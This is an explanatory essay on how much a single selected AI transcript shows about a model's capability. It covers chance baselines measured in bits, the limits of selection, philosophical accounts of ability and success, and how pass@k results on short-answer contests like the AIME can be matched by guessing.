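# What one selected AI transcript can prove about capability

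## How a selected output can count as evidence

A selected transcript is the record of one run of an AI model, chosen from several or many runs to show others. Claims about what AI systems can do often rest on such records. Someone publishes a poem, a proof or a working program and says a model wrote it, and a sceptic answers that the model got lucky. The sceptic is sometimes right and sometimes clearly wrong, and we can usually find out which with a short calculation.

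Most of the models in question are large language models, which are programs that continue a text. The model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software almost always picks the most likely token, while at 1 it uses the model's probabilities unchanged. The same prompt run twice at temperature 1 will therefore usually produce two different texts. Each is a sample, one of the many outputs the model could give to that prompt. A transcript consists of the prompt, the output and, if the publisher shows it, the reasoning the model wrote in between.

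GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could give very different replies to the same prompt. lsusr, a writer on the forum LessWrong, made a dialogue in which GPT-3 played the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and lsusr wrote the other side. Some readers found the replies more cogent than they had thought GPT-3 capable of. Below the dialogue, lsusr then disclosed having often generated several replies and kept the best, and posted five unselected replies to each of two prompts. One reply to a remark about the rationality movement was just "Yes". Another reply to the same remark said that a grand unified theory of rationality was both correct and useless, and some paragraphs later denied that reason persuades anybody. One reader felt misled, because GPT-3 was known to become incoherent over long texts and the selection had hidden this. Another assumed that people selected the best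 replies in anything they posted from GPT-3.

lsusr was here the selector, the one who picks the output that others see. An automatic grader can do the same job, scoring thousands of outputs and passing on one. Either way the audience sees a success and not the failures around it, and often nobody says how many there were.

### What one success is supposed to show

Read modestly, a selected transcript shows that the model can produce a result of this kind at least sometimes. A claim about the success rate, the share of independent attempts under fixed conditions that succeed, is stronger. People impressed by a transcript tend to move from the first claim to the second.

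One selected output can prove that a model is able to solve a problem, even if the model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts. A user who wants the solution would then need a thousand attempts on average, and somebody would have to find the correct one. This is easy with a checker, a procedure that decides whether an output is correct without trusting whoever made it. Otherwise, a person has to read a thousand candidates, most of which may look plausible. Working reliably is harder still. A model that gets each step right nine times in ten will complete a twenty-step job without a mistake only about 12% of the time.

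Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, warned that one success is not strong evidence that a model can do a task in general, especially if someone picked it for a demonstration. His example was a drawing of a unicorn that GPT-4 produced by writing instructions in a graphics language. Models can memorise particular examples or strategies without acquiring reasoning that carries over to other cases. Bowman's warning concerns general ability, though, and doesn't undermine the existence claim that GPT-4 produced this drawing.

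### The objection from luck, made exact

The chance-generation objection to the existence claim is that the output was a lucky draw that somebody noticed and kept, so it reveals no capability. To test this, one has to name a process that lacks the capability, such as guessing, and calculate the probability p that a single attempt by that process would count as a success. The dispute is over whether the model's own success rate, which is usually unknown, exceeds p.

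Suppose the process makes N independent attempts. Each fails with probability 1 - p, all of them fail with probability (1 - p)^N, and so the probability of at least one success is

1 - (1 - p)^N ≤ Np.

The bound on the right holds because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. This is true even if the attempts depend on one another, as attempts with the same model and similar prompts often do.

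Logarithms turn the multiplication into a subtraction. A success with probability p is worth -log2 p bits, so a probability of 1/2 is worth one bit and a probability of 1/4 is worth two. Choosing among N outputs can account for at most log2 N bits. If b bits remain after subtracting those, the chance that luck and selection together would produce the success is at most 2^-b.

If a model answers a four-option question correctly once in ten tries, that success is not evidence of capability. A guesser is right with probability 1/4 on each try, so a correct answer is worth two bits, and selecting one try from ten can explain up to 3.3. The exact probability that a guesser gets at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 - 0.75^10, or 94%. Contest problems whose answers are short whole numbers have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

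If the guesser would reach a result with probability 2^-200, and someone picked that result from a billion attempts, selection explains at most 30 of the 200 bits, because a billion is about 2^30. The chance of any such success among the billion is at most about 2^-170, or less than one in 10^51. Hiding the failures therefore does almost nothing to weaken the evidence against guessing. Even a quadrillion hidden outputs, more than 100,000 for every person alive, would account for only 50 bits.

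Repeated success helps when a single success could easily happen by chance. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test that draws five solutions to each problem at temperature 1, because one draw can succeed or fail by accident. The test counts a correct attempt as evidence that the model can solve the problem, but not that it does so consistently. The paper adds that one correct multiple-choice answer may be a guess and that a majority of correct answers is better evidence. A model guessing at random among four options would get at least one of five answers right 76% of the time, but at least three right only 10% of the time.

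The limit of log2 N is a worst case, reached when the selector can recognise exactly the rare output that matters. On average, selection does less. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that taking the best of n outputs shifts the output distribution by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log n - (n - 1)/n. This divergence is the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For n = 4, the bound is 0.64 with natural logarithms, or about 0.9 bits, compared with the worst-case limit of 2 bits.

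When a person selects replies throughout a dialogue, the N in the formula has to count the paths open to the selector. If the person keeps the best of four replies in each of ten rounds, the model has generated only 40 replies, but the finished dialogue is one of 4^10 possible paths, about a million, and the choices may have contributed up to 20 bits. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, Gwern counted his own work on an illustration this way. He estimated that five to ten rounds of picking one image out of four contributed less than 20 bits, and called all his figures upper bounds because his choices were probably predictable in part. A commenter on lsusr's dialogue had proposed a similar way of counting for GPT-3, which divides the possible continuations into two equally likely halves and credits the human with one bit for choosing a half, or none if a coin decides.

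### Luck compared with what?

Everything so far depends on p, and p depends on the chance baseline, which is the stated process for producing outputs without the capability. The same output can be extremely unlikely under one baseline and common under another.

The most famous baseline is the monkey at the typewriter. The French mathematician Émile Borel used typing monkeys to illustrate his theory of probability in 1913, but a similar idea goes back to Cicero, who doubted that letters thrown on the ground would ever form one verse of Ennius. Scientific American's *The Mathematical Case for Monkeys Producing Shakespeare—Eventually* uses the example of a keyboard with 52 letter keys, on which six random keystrokes spell "banana" with probability (1/52)^6, about one in 20 billion. After ten billion keystrokes, there is around a 40% chance that the word has appeared. (The bound Np gives 51%,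 close enough for most purposes.) Longer texts are too improbable to expect by chance. In 2024, the data analyst Ergon Cugler de Moraes Silva extrapolated that a random character generator would need about 2.68 × 10^69 characters to produce a single line from Hamlet, which corresponds to about 230 bits.

The sceptic is right that an infinite number of random attempts would produce any text, but with a finite number, the argument fails after a few dozen characters.

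Uniform typing is still a bad baseline for a language model, because any fluent sentence, even a false one, defeats the objection. A random keystroke on 52 keys carries 5.7 bits, while Gwern estimates that the wording of a typical image prompt, which is very predictable English, carries perhaps less than half a bit per character. A correct paragraph is therefore improbable under uniform typing mostly because it is in English, and nobody disputes that language models can write English.

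A fairer baseline assumes the model is fluent and lacks only the disputed skill. In a hypothetical example, someone asks a model for a prime factor of a number that is the product of two different 30-digit primes, and the model gives one. Either prime would be correct, and division confirms the answer.

| Chance baseline | Chance of a correct factor | Worth of the success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform typing of 30 letters and digits | about 3 × 10^-54 | 178 bits |
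| Fluent text without the skill: a random 30-digit number ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 | about 6 × 10^-30 | 97 bits |
| Blind search with a checker: a trillion such numbers, each tested by division | at most 6 × 10^-18 | 57 bits |

All three leave enough bits to dismiss luck. But ordinary software can easily factor a number of this size. If the model could run such software during the attempt, the relevant baseline is a process that runs the program and copies out the result, and that process succeeds every time. The transcript would then provide zero bits of evidence that the model can find factors by itself, though it might still show that the model can choose a suitable program to call.

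Many AI systems now generate candidates in bulk and use a checker to discard the bad ones. When the space of candidates is small, even a blind search of this kind succeeds without any insight. Suppose a puzzle has 2^40 possible solutions, about a trillion, and only one is correct. Finding it in a single guess would provide 40 bits of evidence, but a program that makes a trillion random guesses will find it about 60% of the time. A success by such a system is therefore weak evidence of skill unless the system needed far fewer candidates than random guessing would.

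*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The same condition applies to the figure of 2^-170. A probability that small rules out blind luck, but it doesn't make other explanations less likely. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the answer was in the training data, or that the checker accepted a wrong proof, then the chance that the transcript misleads is about one in a thousand, and more bits do not reduce it.

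### Which attempts count

The publisher of a transcript may know how many attempts they made, but that number is often too small to use as N. Suppose ten thousand people each try a task 100 times, and a guesser succeeds with probability one in a million per attempt. One person succeeds and posts the transcript. That person can honestly report 100 attempts and calculate that the chance of succeeding by luck was one in ten thousand. But the group made a million attempts, so the chance that at least one person would succeed by luck was 63%. The reader saw this transcript because it succeeded, so N has to include the attempts of everyone whose success would have reached the reader in its place.

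The range of results that would have counted as a success matters just as much. A given 41-character line of Hamlet is as improbable as any other string of 41 random characters, and some string always comes out. Improbability is therefore evidence against chance only when somebody has fixed the target beforehand. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) states the rule that if one specifies an event of negligible probability before a trial, one can be practically certain that it will not happen in that trial. The paper adds that the rule fails if one specifies too many such events or repeats the trial too often. In principle, the bound for AI transcripts is easy to correct. If M different results, each with probability p, would have impressed the same audience, the bound becomes NMp, and the selector has used at most log2 M further bits.

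A mathematical conjecture stated years before the run is a suitable target, particularly if a checker decides what counts as a proof. Literary quality is much harder to specify in advance. A reader who finds a generated dialogue profound could have found many other dialogues profound for different reasons, so nobody can say what M was.

One way to avoid this bookkeeping would be to agree on a probability so small that no amount of searching would matter. Borel tried something like this. He was one of a group of French mathematicians who held that probability theory applies to the world through the principle that events of very small probability do not happen, a principle now named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot. Shafer and Vovk (2006), in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*, trace its history and note that Borel, like Andrei Kolmogorov after him,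 applied it to an event singled out in advance. In 1930 Borel published a short article on "universally negligible" probabilities, which *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation* (2021) discusses. By 1939 he had settled on separate thresholds of 10^-6 for the human scale, 10^-15 for the terrestrial scale and 10^-50 for the cosmic scale, or about 20, 50 and 166 bits.

Borel's derivation of the figures is more useful than the figures themselves, because each threshold is a p with an N already built into it. TalkOrigins, a website that answers creationist arguments, reconstructs the derivation from his popular book *Probability and Life*. The first threshold came from the chance of dying in Paris traffic, about one in a million, which people disregard when they go out. Borel then divided by the population of the world, which he rounded to a billion, and got 10^-15. For the cosmic scale, he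 multiplied the number of observable stars, 10^9, by 10^20 possible observations of them, and chose a probability far below the inverse of the product. He conceded that his law lacked precision and that the cut-off would vary with the circumstances.

Creationist writers later cited a "Borel's law", according to which nothing with a probability below 10^-50 ever happens, and applied it to the origin of life. They calculated their probabilities as if atoms came together at random. TalkOrigins objects that no such law exists and that random assembly is the wrong baseline. Borel himself declined to make the calculation because matter has properties that favour some arrangements over others. Someone makes the same mistake if they calculate the odds of a correct AI answer as if every character were equally likely, then conclude that the model must have reasoned.

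No single threshold works for AI transcripts either. The number of bits required depends on how many attempts and targets there were and on how surprising the capability would be. A reader who gave the capability odds of one in a million beforehand needs 20 bits more than a reader who thought it as likely as not. The result with probability 2^-200 is strong enough in all these cases. A success worth 25 bits may be convincing in a small laboratory test with a fixed question but not on social media.

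### What one success tells about the success rate

Once luck is out of the question, the model's own success rate r must be above zero, and one may ask how far above. If the tester reports the number of tries, a lower limit follows. The usual method looks for the rate at which at least one success in N tries would have had a probability of only 5%:

1 - (1 - r)^N = 0.05, which gives r = 1 - 0.95^(1/N).

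Any lower rate would give the observed success a probability below 5%, so this value is the one-sided 95% lower bound. The bound is 5% for one success in one try, about 0.5% for one in ten, and about 0.05% for one in a hundred. It assumes independent tries under the same conditions, and it is the same whether the tester fixed N in advance or stopped at the first success.

Success at the first and only try is weak evidence of reliability, because a model that fails nineteen times in twenty could still produce it. The count of tries must also include those made by other people. If a hundred people each made one try and the reader hears only from the one who succeeded, the number of tries (N) is 100.

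When the number of attempts is unknown, a selected success sets no positive lower bound on the success rate. Even if the rate were one in a trillion, enough hidden attempts would make a success likely. A single transcript can therefore establish that the rate exceeds the chance baseline while leaving it uncertain by many orders of magnitude. Narrowing that range requires someone to publish the failures.

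### Why selection does not spoil every claim

Statisticians have good reason to distrust selected results. In p-hacking, a researcher runs many analyses and reports those that happen to cross the threshold of significance, usually 5%. With 20 independent tests and no real effect, at least one test will cross that threshold 64% of the time. A result at the 5% level provides 4.3 bits of evidence, but choosing among 20 tests can account for up to 4.3 bits, so reporting the one significant test and hiding the other nineteen leaves no evidence of an effect.

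Researchers who test language models often make the same mistake. They try many prompts on a small set of questions, report the best score, and compare it with the average score of a random guesser. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, pointed out that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, a single guesser scores 50% on average, and the best of ten scores 57.5%. On 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best score to average 57.5%. They ran six small models on 16 tasks with up to 200 prompts each. The best prompt beat the ordinary random baseline in 255 of 288 experiments, but in 56 of those 255 it failed to beat the stronger baseline. The chance that the best of t guessers matches a given score is 1 - (1 - p)^t, where p is the chance that a single guesser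 matches it. This is the same formula as before, with t in place of N.

Those results failed because they provided only a few bits of evidence even before accounting for selection. A test result with a probability of 10^-12 by chance would still be strong evidence if it were the best of 20, or even of a million, because picking the best of N results raises that probability by at most a factor of N.

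The claims themselves also differ. A researcher who reports that a drug works, or that a prompt raises accuracy, makes a claim about what happens on the whole, so nineteen hidden tests that found no effect count against it. An existence claim, such as "The model can do this at least sometimes", is still true if the model failed in nineteen other runs, or in a thousand. A reader can also often check the selected output directly. A proof that passes a sound checker is valid no matter how many attempts it took, whereas a reader can't tell whether a significant test result was a fluke by inspecting it.

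The best-known statement of the asymmetry between success and failure came from Gwern on 17 July 2020, some weeks after GPT-3 appeared. He reminded its users: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He was responding to people who posted GPT-3's blunders as proof of what it could never do. Most of the time when GPT-3 had failed him, he explained, he had eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. Bowman later reached a similar view, that positive results on well-designed measures are much more reliable than negative ones.

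In the terms used here, the maxim is nearly exact in saying that sampling cannot prove the absence of knowledge. A hundred failures in a row put the success rate below about 3%, with 95% confidence, for that prompt and those settings, but they put no limit on what another prompt might achieve. A success proves the presence of knowledge only if a guesser could not have done as well, so a correct answer to a four-option question is not enough. "Knowledge" is also the right word, because a model that recites a solution from its training data has shown knowledge by any ordinary standard, but has given no evidence about whether it could have found the solution itself.

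## A lucky dart throw: whether one success shows an ability

Gwern's maxim that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge depends on the assumption that anyone who does a thing is able to do it. Philosophers disputed this assumption long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) quotes a counterexample from Anthony Kenny's *Will, Freedom and Power* (1975), in which a hopeless darts player hits the bull, the small circle at the centre of the board, once in a lifetime. He can't repeat the throw because, according to Kenny, he doesn't have the ability to hit the bull, so he has done something he was not able to do.

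J. L. Austin's lecture "Ifs and Cans" (1956) contains the opposite case, a golfer who tries to sink an easy putt and misses. A good golfer doesn't lose the ability to sink easy putts by missing one.

If Kenny is right, a transcript can record a real and correct result without showing that the model is able to produce it. Whether he is right depends on what "able" means, and later philosophers have proposed several exact definitions.

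### General and specific ability

Part of the disagreement is only about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which John Maier and Sophie Kikkert revised in 2025, distinguishes general from specific ability with the example of a trained tennis player. She has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court and has no racquet. She also has the specific ability when she is standing at the service line with a ball and a racquet, because nothing prevents her from serving.

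In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) ties specific ability to one action at one place and time, such as hitting the bull at 3 pm today. A good player who is drunk at 3 pm may lack that specific ability while keeping the general one. Mandelkern points out that nobody thinks a single hit shows that a player can hit bulls in general. If Kenny meant only that one hit doesn't show general ability, he was right.

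The distinction between specific and general ability also makes Austin's golfer less puzzling. Under the conditional analysis, the simplest definition of ability, a person can do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. The golfer tried and missed, so by this definition he couldn't sink the putt. A defender of the analysis can reply that it defines specific ability, which the golfer lacked on that stroke, and that he still had the general ability to sink such putts.

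But Kenny did mean more than that. He never knew whether "seize" was an exception to the rule about "i" before "e", so he guessed, and was right half the time. He claimed that each time he guessed right, he spelled the word correctly even though he could not spell it. This is a claim about specific ability. Applied to darts, it means the player was unable to hit the bull even on the throw that hit it.

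### Does hitting the bull entail being able to hit it?

Kenny rejected the principle, which Mandelkern calls Success, that anyone who tries to do something and does it was able to do it. A simple argument for the principle is that it sounds contradictory to say that a player might try to hit the bullseye and succeed, but can't hit it. The principle is even harder to deny after the throw. In *Abilities and Success*, Boylan (2019) imagines a terrible player who has just hit the bullseye by a fluke. Anyone who knows that he hit it on that throw has to concede that he was able to hit it on that throw.

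One analysis that supports the principle treats ability as a kind of possibility. On this view, a person can do something if they do it in at least one possible situation where they and their circumstances are the same. Whatever actually happens is possible, so success entails ability. But this makes ability too easy to have. Mandelkern's example is Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye by luck about once in a thousand throws. It is possible for her to hit it on her next throw, but if she said that she could, most people wouldn't agree.

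The argument against the principle starts from the idea that a person who can do something has control over it. Kenny supported this with the example of a pack of cards. He can pick a card that is either red or black when asked, but he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. If picking a card of some colour entailed being able to pick that colour, he would have one of those two abilities whenever he picked a card.

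Boylan illustrates the point with a bad player who always hits the board somewhere. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the dart will land in at least one of them. If success entails ability, then there is some particular region, a millionth of the board, that the player can hit on this throw. Boylan calls that "an incredible boast".

Some philosophers define ability in a way that requires control. According to Malte Willer, a person is able to do something only if they would have a good chance of succeeding if they tried. Jaster's definition, which she calls a success view, requires the person to succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do it. A player who hits the bull once in a thousand throws lacks the ability under both definitions.

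Boylan tries to keep what is right in both views by comparing "can" with "will". Suppose a ruler will toss a coin tonight to decide whether to fight a sea battle tomorrow. On a long-standing view, the prediction that there will be a battle is neither true nor false today, but if the battle takes place, people say the prediction was right. Boylan defines "can" so that it works the same way. A person can do something if some action available to them would settle that they do it. Before the throw, nothing the player can do settles where the dart lands, so "I can hit the bull" is neither true nor false, and the same holds for the boast about any numbered region. After a hit, the outcome is settled, and it is correct to say the player was able to hit the bull.

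Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan had proposed a closely related definition, the act conditional analysis, in *Agentive Modals* (2016). On this analysis, someone can do a thing if there is some practically available action such that, if they try it, they do the thing. This covers cases where trying to do the thing directly would fail. Suppose the wires behind two lift buttons are crossed, so a passenger who tries to reach the second floor ends up on the third. She can still get to the second floor, because she would arrive there if she tried to reach the third.

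The table applies these definitions to Susie's next throw.

| What "Susie can hit the bull on this throw" means | Before the throw | After a lucky hit |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: she hits it in some possible situation like this one | true | true |
| Conditional: if she tries, she will hit it | 0.1% likely to be true | true |
| Act conditional: there is an available action such that, if she tries it, she hits the bull | 0.1% likely to be true, if aiming at the bull is the only way | true |
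| Boylan's version: some available action settles that she hits it | neither true nor false | true, looking back |
| Control as a threshold: she would have a good chance if she tried | false | false |

Mandelkern once held that ability requires control. *Agentive Modals* describes ability claims as "a kind of hypothetical guarantee", and he quotes this as an example of the view he now rejects. His main argument against it starts from the question of how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit a bullseye at 3 pm. The natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would have to be zero, because everybody knows that she has no control over where the dart lands.

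Mandelkern separates the chance that she can hit the bullseye, which some people put at 0.1%, from the chance that she will. He supposes that there is only a 50% chance that she throws at all. The chance that she hits the bullseye then falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she can hit it stays at 0.1%. He treats Kenny's cards the same way. Before the draw, there is a 50% chance that a person can draw a red card and a 50% chance that they can draw a black one, so one of the two claims is true, but nobody knows which.

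According to Mandelkern, Boylan's later article, "Does Success Entail Ability?" (2020), made control a presupposition of ability claims. Mandelkern replies that the question about Susie's chances would then sound defective, like asking how likely a tenant is to miss another rent payment when he has never missed one. But people understand the question about Susie and answer it easily.

Mandelkern's evidence comes from his own judgments, some informal polling, and a few speakers of Hindi and French, so it is suggestive at best. It also concerns only the meaning of the word "can". Someone deciding whether to rely on Susie's aim needs to know how often she hits, whichever definition is correct. Mandelkern also allows that general ability very plausibly involves control.

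If success entails specific ability, an AI transcript shows only that the model was able to produce the output on that run, which nobody doubted. The existence claim goes a little further, because it is about what the model can do at least sometimes. It is true of Susie, who hits the bull now and then but lacks the general ability to hit it.

People may call a success lucky because it was surprising or because it was a fluke. Kirley (2022) distinguishes surprising success from fluky success, which luck prevents from being intentional, and argues that a surprising success need not be a fluke. A model may likewise surprise its users with a proof that it would find again on most runs. Their surprise depends on what they expected of the model, so it doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

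### What it means for a model to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) apply this literature to AI. They observe that people constantly talk about what models can do without examining what it means for a model to have a capability. They mean general capabilities, such as adding two-digit numbers or telling whether a film review is positive.

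Harding and Sharadin argue that succeeding at one instance of a task doesn't show that a model has the ability. Their example is UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal probability, from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any text, including a correct answer to any question, but they hold that it has very few abilities. They conclude that more reliable success is stronger evidence of an ability, and that this is why people treat a single "cherry-picked" example as weak evidence.

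Success must also be more than a coincidence. If someone tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add. High scores can mislead too. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another largely by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. When they wrote examples on which those rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance dropped.

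Harding and Sharadin's own definition adapts the conditional analysis. They say a model is "trying" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task, but they don't claim that the model has a will or intentions. On their definition, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the temperature, under which it reliably succeeds across instances of the task when it tries.

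Their test for trying is to change the input and see whether the output changes. If the model is really adding, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" should not. An evaluator runs many instances under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that fail this test, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest. This allows for models that have a skill but seldom use it. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and its refusals don't count as failures because they aren't attempts.

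Other researchers also define capability in terms of repeated success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test items, which one sample is not enough to establish. The paper is also cautious about single failures, since a model may miss an item because of an unlucky draw, an ambiguous question or software that misreads its answer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability by a minimum probability of success, to exclude "lucky guesses". It distinguishes tasks on which a model meets that threshold from tasks on which its chance of success is practically zero, and leaves a region between them. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would usually fall into that region.

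By all these definitions, a single success is not enough to count as a capability. But the claim that no language model can produce an original mathematical idea is universal, so one counterexample refutes it, even if the model would need a thousand more attempts to produce another.

Both positions are correct, because they answer different questions. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that, in one sense, a model must be capable of something it has just done. They set this sense aside because under it UNIFORM would count as capable of nearly everything.

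Comparing the model with a chance baseline weakens that objection to the existence claim. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, UNIFORM produces a given 100-token answer with probability of about 10^-470. A model that produces it once in a thousand runs therefore does something that UNIFORM does not do in practice.

### A model that succeeds once in 1,000 runs

Suppose a model solves a certain open-ended problem in one run out of every 1,000, and that each run costs ten cents. (One observed success in 1,000 runs would not establish this rate, because the 95% lower bound would be only about 0.005%. Assume that somebody has measured it over many more runs.)

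A user with a fast, free checker that is never wrong can run the model until an output passes, at an average cost of $100. The chance of at least one success in k runs, known as pass@k, is 63% for 1,000 runs, 95% for 3,000 and 99% for about 4,600.

A user who has to act on the first answer will be wrong 999 times in 1,000. If an expert has to spend an hour checking each candidate, finding the solution will take about 1,000 expert hours on average, and doing the work without the model might well be quicker. The model's success rate is the same for all three users, but they differ in how easily they can recognise the correct output.

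An unreliable checker helps little when correct outputs are this rare. There are 999 wrong outputs for every correct one, so a checker that passes all the correct outputs and 1% of the wrong ones will pass about ten wrong answers for each right one. Only about 9% of accepted answers would then be correct. To raise that to 99%, the checker must pass no more than about one in 100,000 wrong outputs.

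Mandelkern's definition for machines helps explain why people describe such a model differently. When we say that a lift can carry 3,000 pounds, the person trying is whoever loads it. For a language model, that person is the user. If the user can send the prompt only once, the chance of getting the solution is 0.1%. If the user can send it 3,000 times and check every output, the chance is 95%.

Mandelkern also describes a woman who can afford one ticket in a lottery with 1,000 numbers. Asked how likely it is that she can win, one may answer one in 1,000, because that is her chance if she buys a ticket, or certain, because she can buy any ticket, including the winning one. For a language model, something like the winning ticket is a seed that leads to success, where the seed is the number that starts off the software's random choices. Publishing a successful transcript with its seed may let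 others replay the success every time on the same software and hardware. This would help show that the transcript is genuine, but the success rate across fresh seeds would still be one in 1,000.

### What the two senses leave unsettled

Two people may disagree about whether this model can solve the problem but agree about every number. If so, they could drop the word "can" and state the success rate, the cost of a run and the cost of a check, though some disagreements would remain.

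Harding and Sharadin note that the success rate needed to show an ability depends on the task, and that for a harmful output such as hate speech, any situation in which the model produces it may be a concern. A model that gives dangerous instructions once in 1,000 requests is useless to a person who asks once and can't tell good instructions from bad. But if it receives a million such requests, it will give those instructions about 1,000 times.

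Another is where the model ends and the software around it begins. Harding and Sharadin count the sampling method among the background conditions, but they also say that elaborate software around a model can amount to a new model. A system that samples 3,000 outputs and returns the one that passes a perfect check solves this problem 95% of the time. Whether to attribute that success to the language model or only to the whole system is partly a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin add that users may be able to do something with a model, such as create malware, even if the model can't do it by itself.

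It can also be unclear why the lone success occurred. In 1,000 runs, the model may have attempted the problem every time and failed 999 times, or it may have written something irrelevant in 998 runs, attempted the problem in the other two and solved it once. These cases differ greatly under Harding and Sharadin's definition, because in the second the model succeeded in half of its attempts. However, Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model rarely tries.

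Harding and Sharadin's test for trying also works poorly on such a success. It requires the model to give the same output when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the model will almost certainly not repeat the correct output on the next run, even with identical wording. Harding and Sharadin say the test is only one possible way to apply their definition, and that evaluators may sometimes have to examine the model's internal states.

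The definition is hardest to apply when the task is a single problem, such as proving one particular conjecture, because reliability across instances means little when there is only one. Once the model has found a valid proof, nobody needs it to find that proof again, so even a success rate of one in a million may have been enough. Finding out whether the model has a general ability to prove conjectures of similar difficulty requires having it attempt others and counting the failures as well as the successes.

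## Short answers that can be guessed: contest mathematics with many attempts

Most tests of mathematical ability in language models are graded only on the final answer, whereas a reader can check a proof line by line. A program extracts a number from the model's response and compares it with the official answer, without checking the working. If the model has hundreds of attempts and needs to be right only once, it may pass by guessing.

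The standard example is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) notes in describing its tests. A correct answer therefore gives just under ten bits of evidence against random guessing. Choosing among 1,024 attempts can account for ten bits, so a correct answer selected from that many attempts is no evidence that the AI did better than guessing.

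### Estimating pass@k

Researchers usually report pass@k, which is 1 - (1 - r)^k for k independent attempts with success rate r. The tester doesn't know r, however, and can only count the number c of correct outputs among n. Putting c/n in place of r gives values that are too low on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed. That paper uses this estimator instead:

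1 - C(n - c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k outputs drawn at random from the n, without putting any back, are all wrong. Any k of the n outputs are themselves k independent attempts, so the fraction equals (1 - r)^k on average and the estimator is unbiased. If 2 outputs out of 100 are correct, it puts pass@10 at 19.1%, while the simple substitution gives 18.3%.

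When k equals n, the estimator is 1 if the model was right at least once and 0 if it never was. So at the right-hand end of a curve drawn this way, a problem the model solved once in 1,024 attempts counts as much as one it solved every time.

### Why the average rises slowly

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. The share of problems solved kept growing with the number of attempts, often roughly in proportion to the logarithm of that number.

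That slow growth is odd, because on any single problem the chance of failing every time, (1 - r)^k, shrinks exponentially. If r is 0.001, it is down to 0.005% after 10,000 attempts. The averages that Brown and colleagues measured instead followed a power law,

-log(average pass@k) ≈ a k^(-b),

with constants a and b that depend on the model and the benchmark. When the average is close to 1, the left-hand side is nearly the share of problems still unsolved.

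Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Using the earlier data for the Pythia models, a family of small language models, they plotted each of 128 competition problems separately. Every problem followed the exponential, and the power law appeared only in the average.

The unsolved share follows a power law because problems differ greatly in difficulty. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k but not those with rates well below it, so the unsolved share is roughly the share of problems with a success rate below 1/k. If the density of success rates r near zero is proportional to r^(b-1), that share is proportional to k^(-b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this and, under mild conditions, its converse. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts would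 only halve the number of unsolved problems.

The problems a model first solves around its thousandth attempt are mostly ones it gets right about once in a thousand attempts. Random guessing has the same success rate on the AIME, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. The curve of problems solved against number of attempts rises smoothly in this region whether the model worked out the answers or guessed them.

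### How far guessing goes on the AIME

For a uniform guesser, each attempt succeeds with probability 1/1000. The probability of at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts is

1 - 0.999^1024 = 1 - 0.359 = 0.641, or about 64%.

The bound Np is slightly above 1 here, so it rules nothing out. On one year's 30 problems, the guesser would get about 19 right at least once.

A model that can rule out some answers does even better, without solving the problem. If it works out that the answer must be a multiple of 8, only 125 candidates remain, and 1,024 random guesses among them will include the right one 99.97% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) reports a more extreme case, a set of probability questions with only 30 different answers in the test. The untrained model got every question right within 8,192 attempts. *INFUSER* (2026) left pure multiple-choice tests out of its pass@k comparison for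 the same reason.

If a model narrows the range of answers and excludes the right one, more attempts won't help. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) gave four small models 4,096 attempts at each of 90 AIME problems. Each model got between 66 and 78 problems right at least once. Uniform random guessing with the same number of attempts would be expected to get 88 or 89. The models did worse than random guessing by this measure, although they would still be the better choice for a single attempt.

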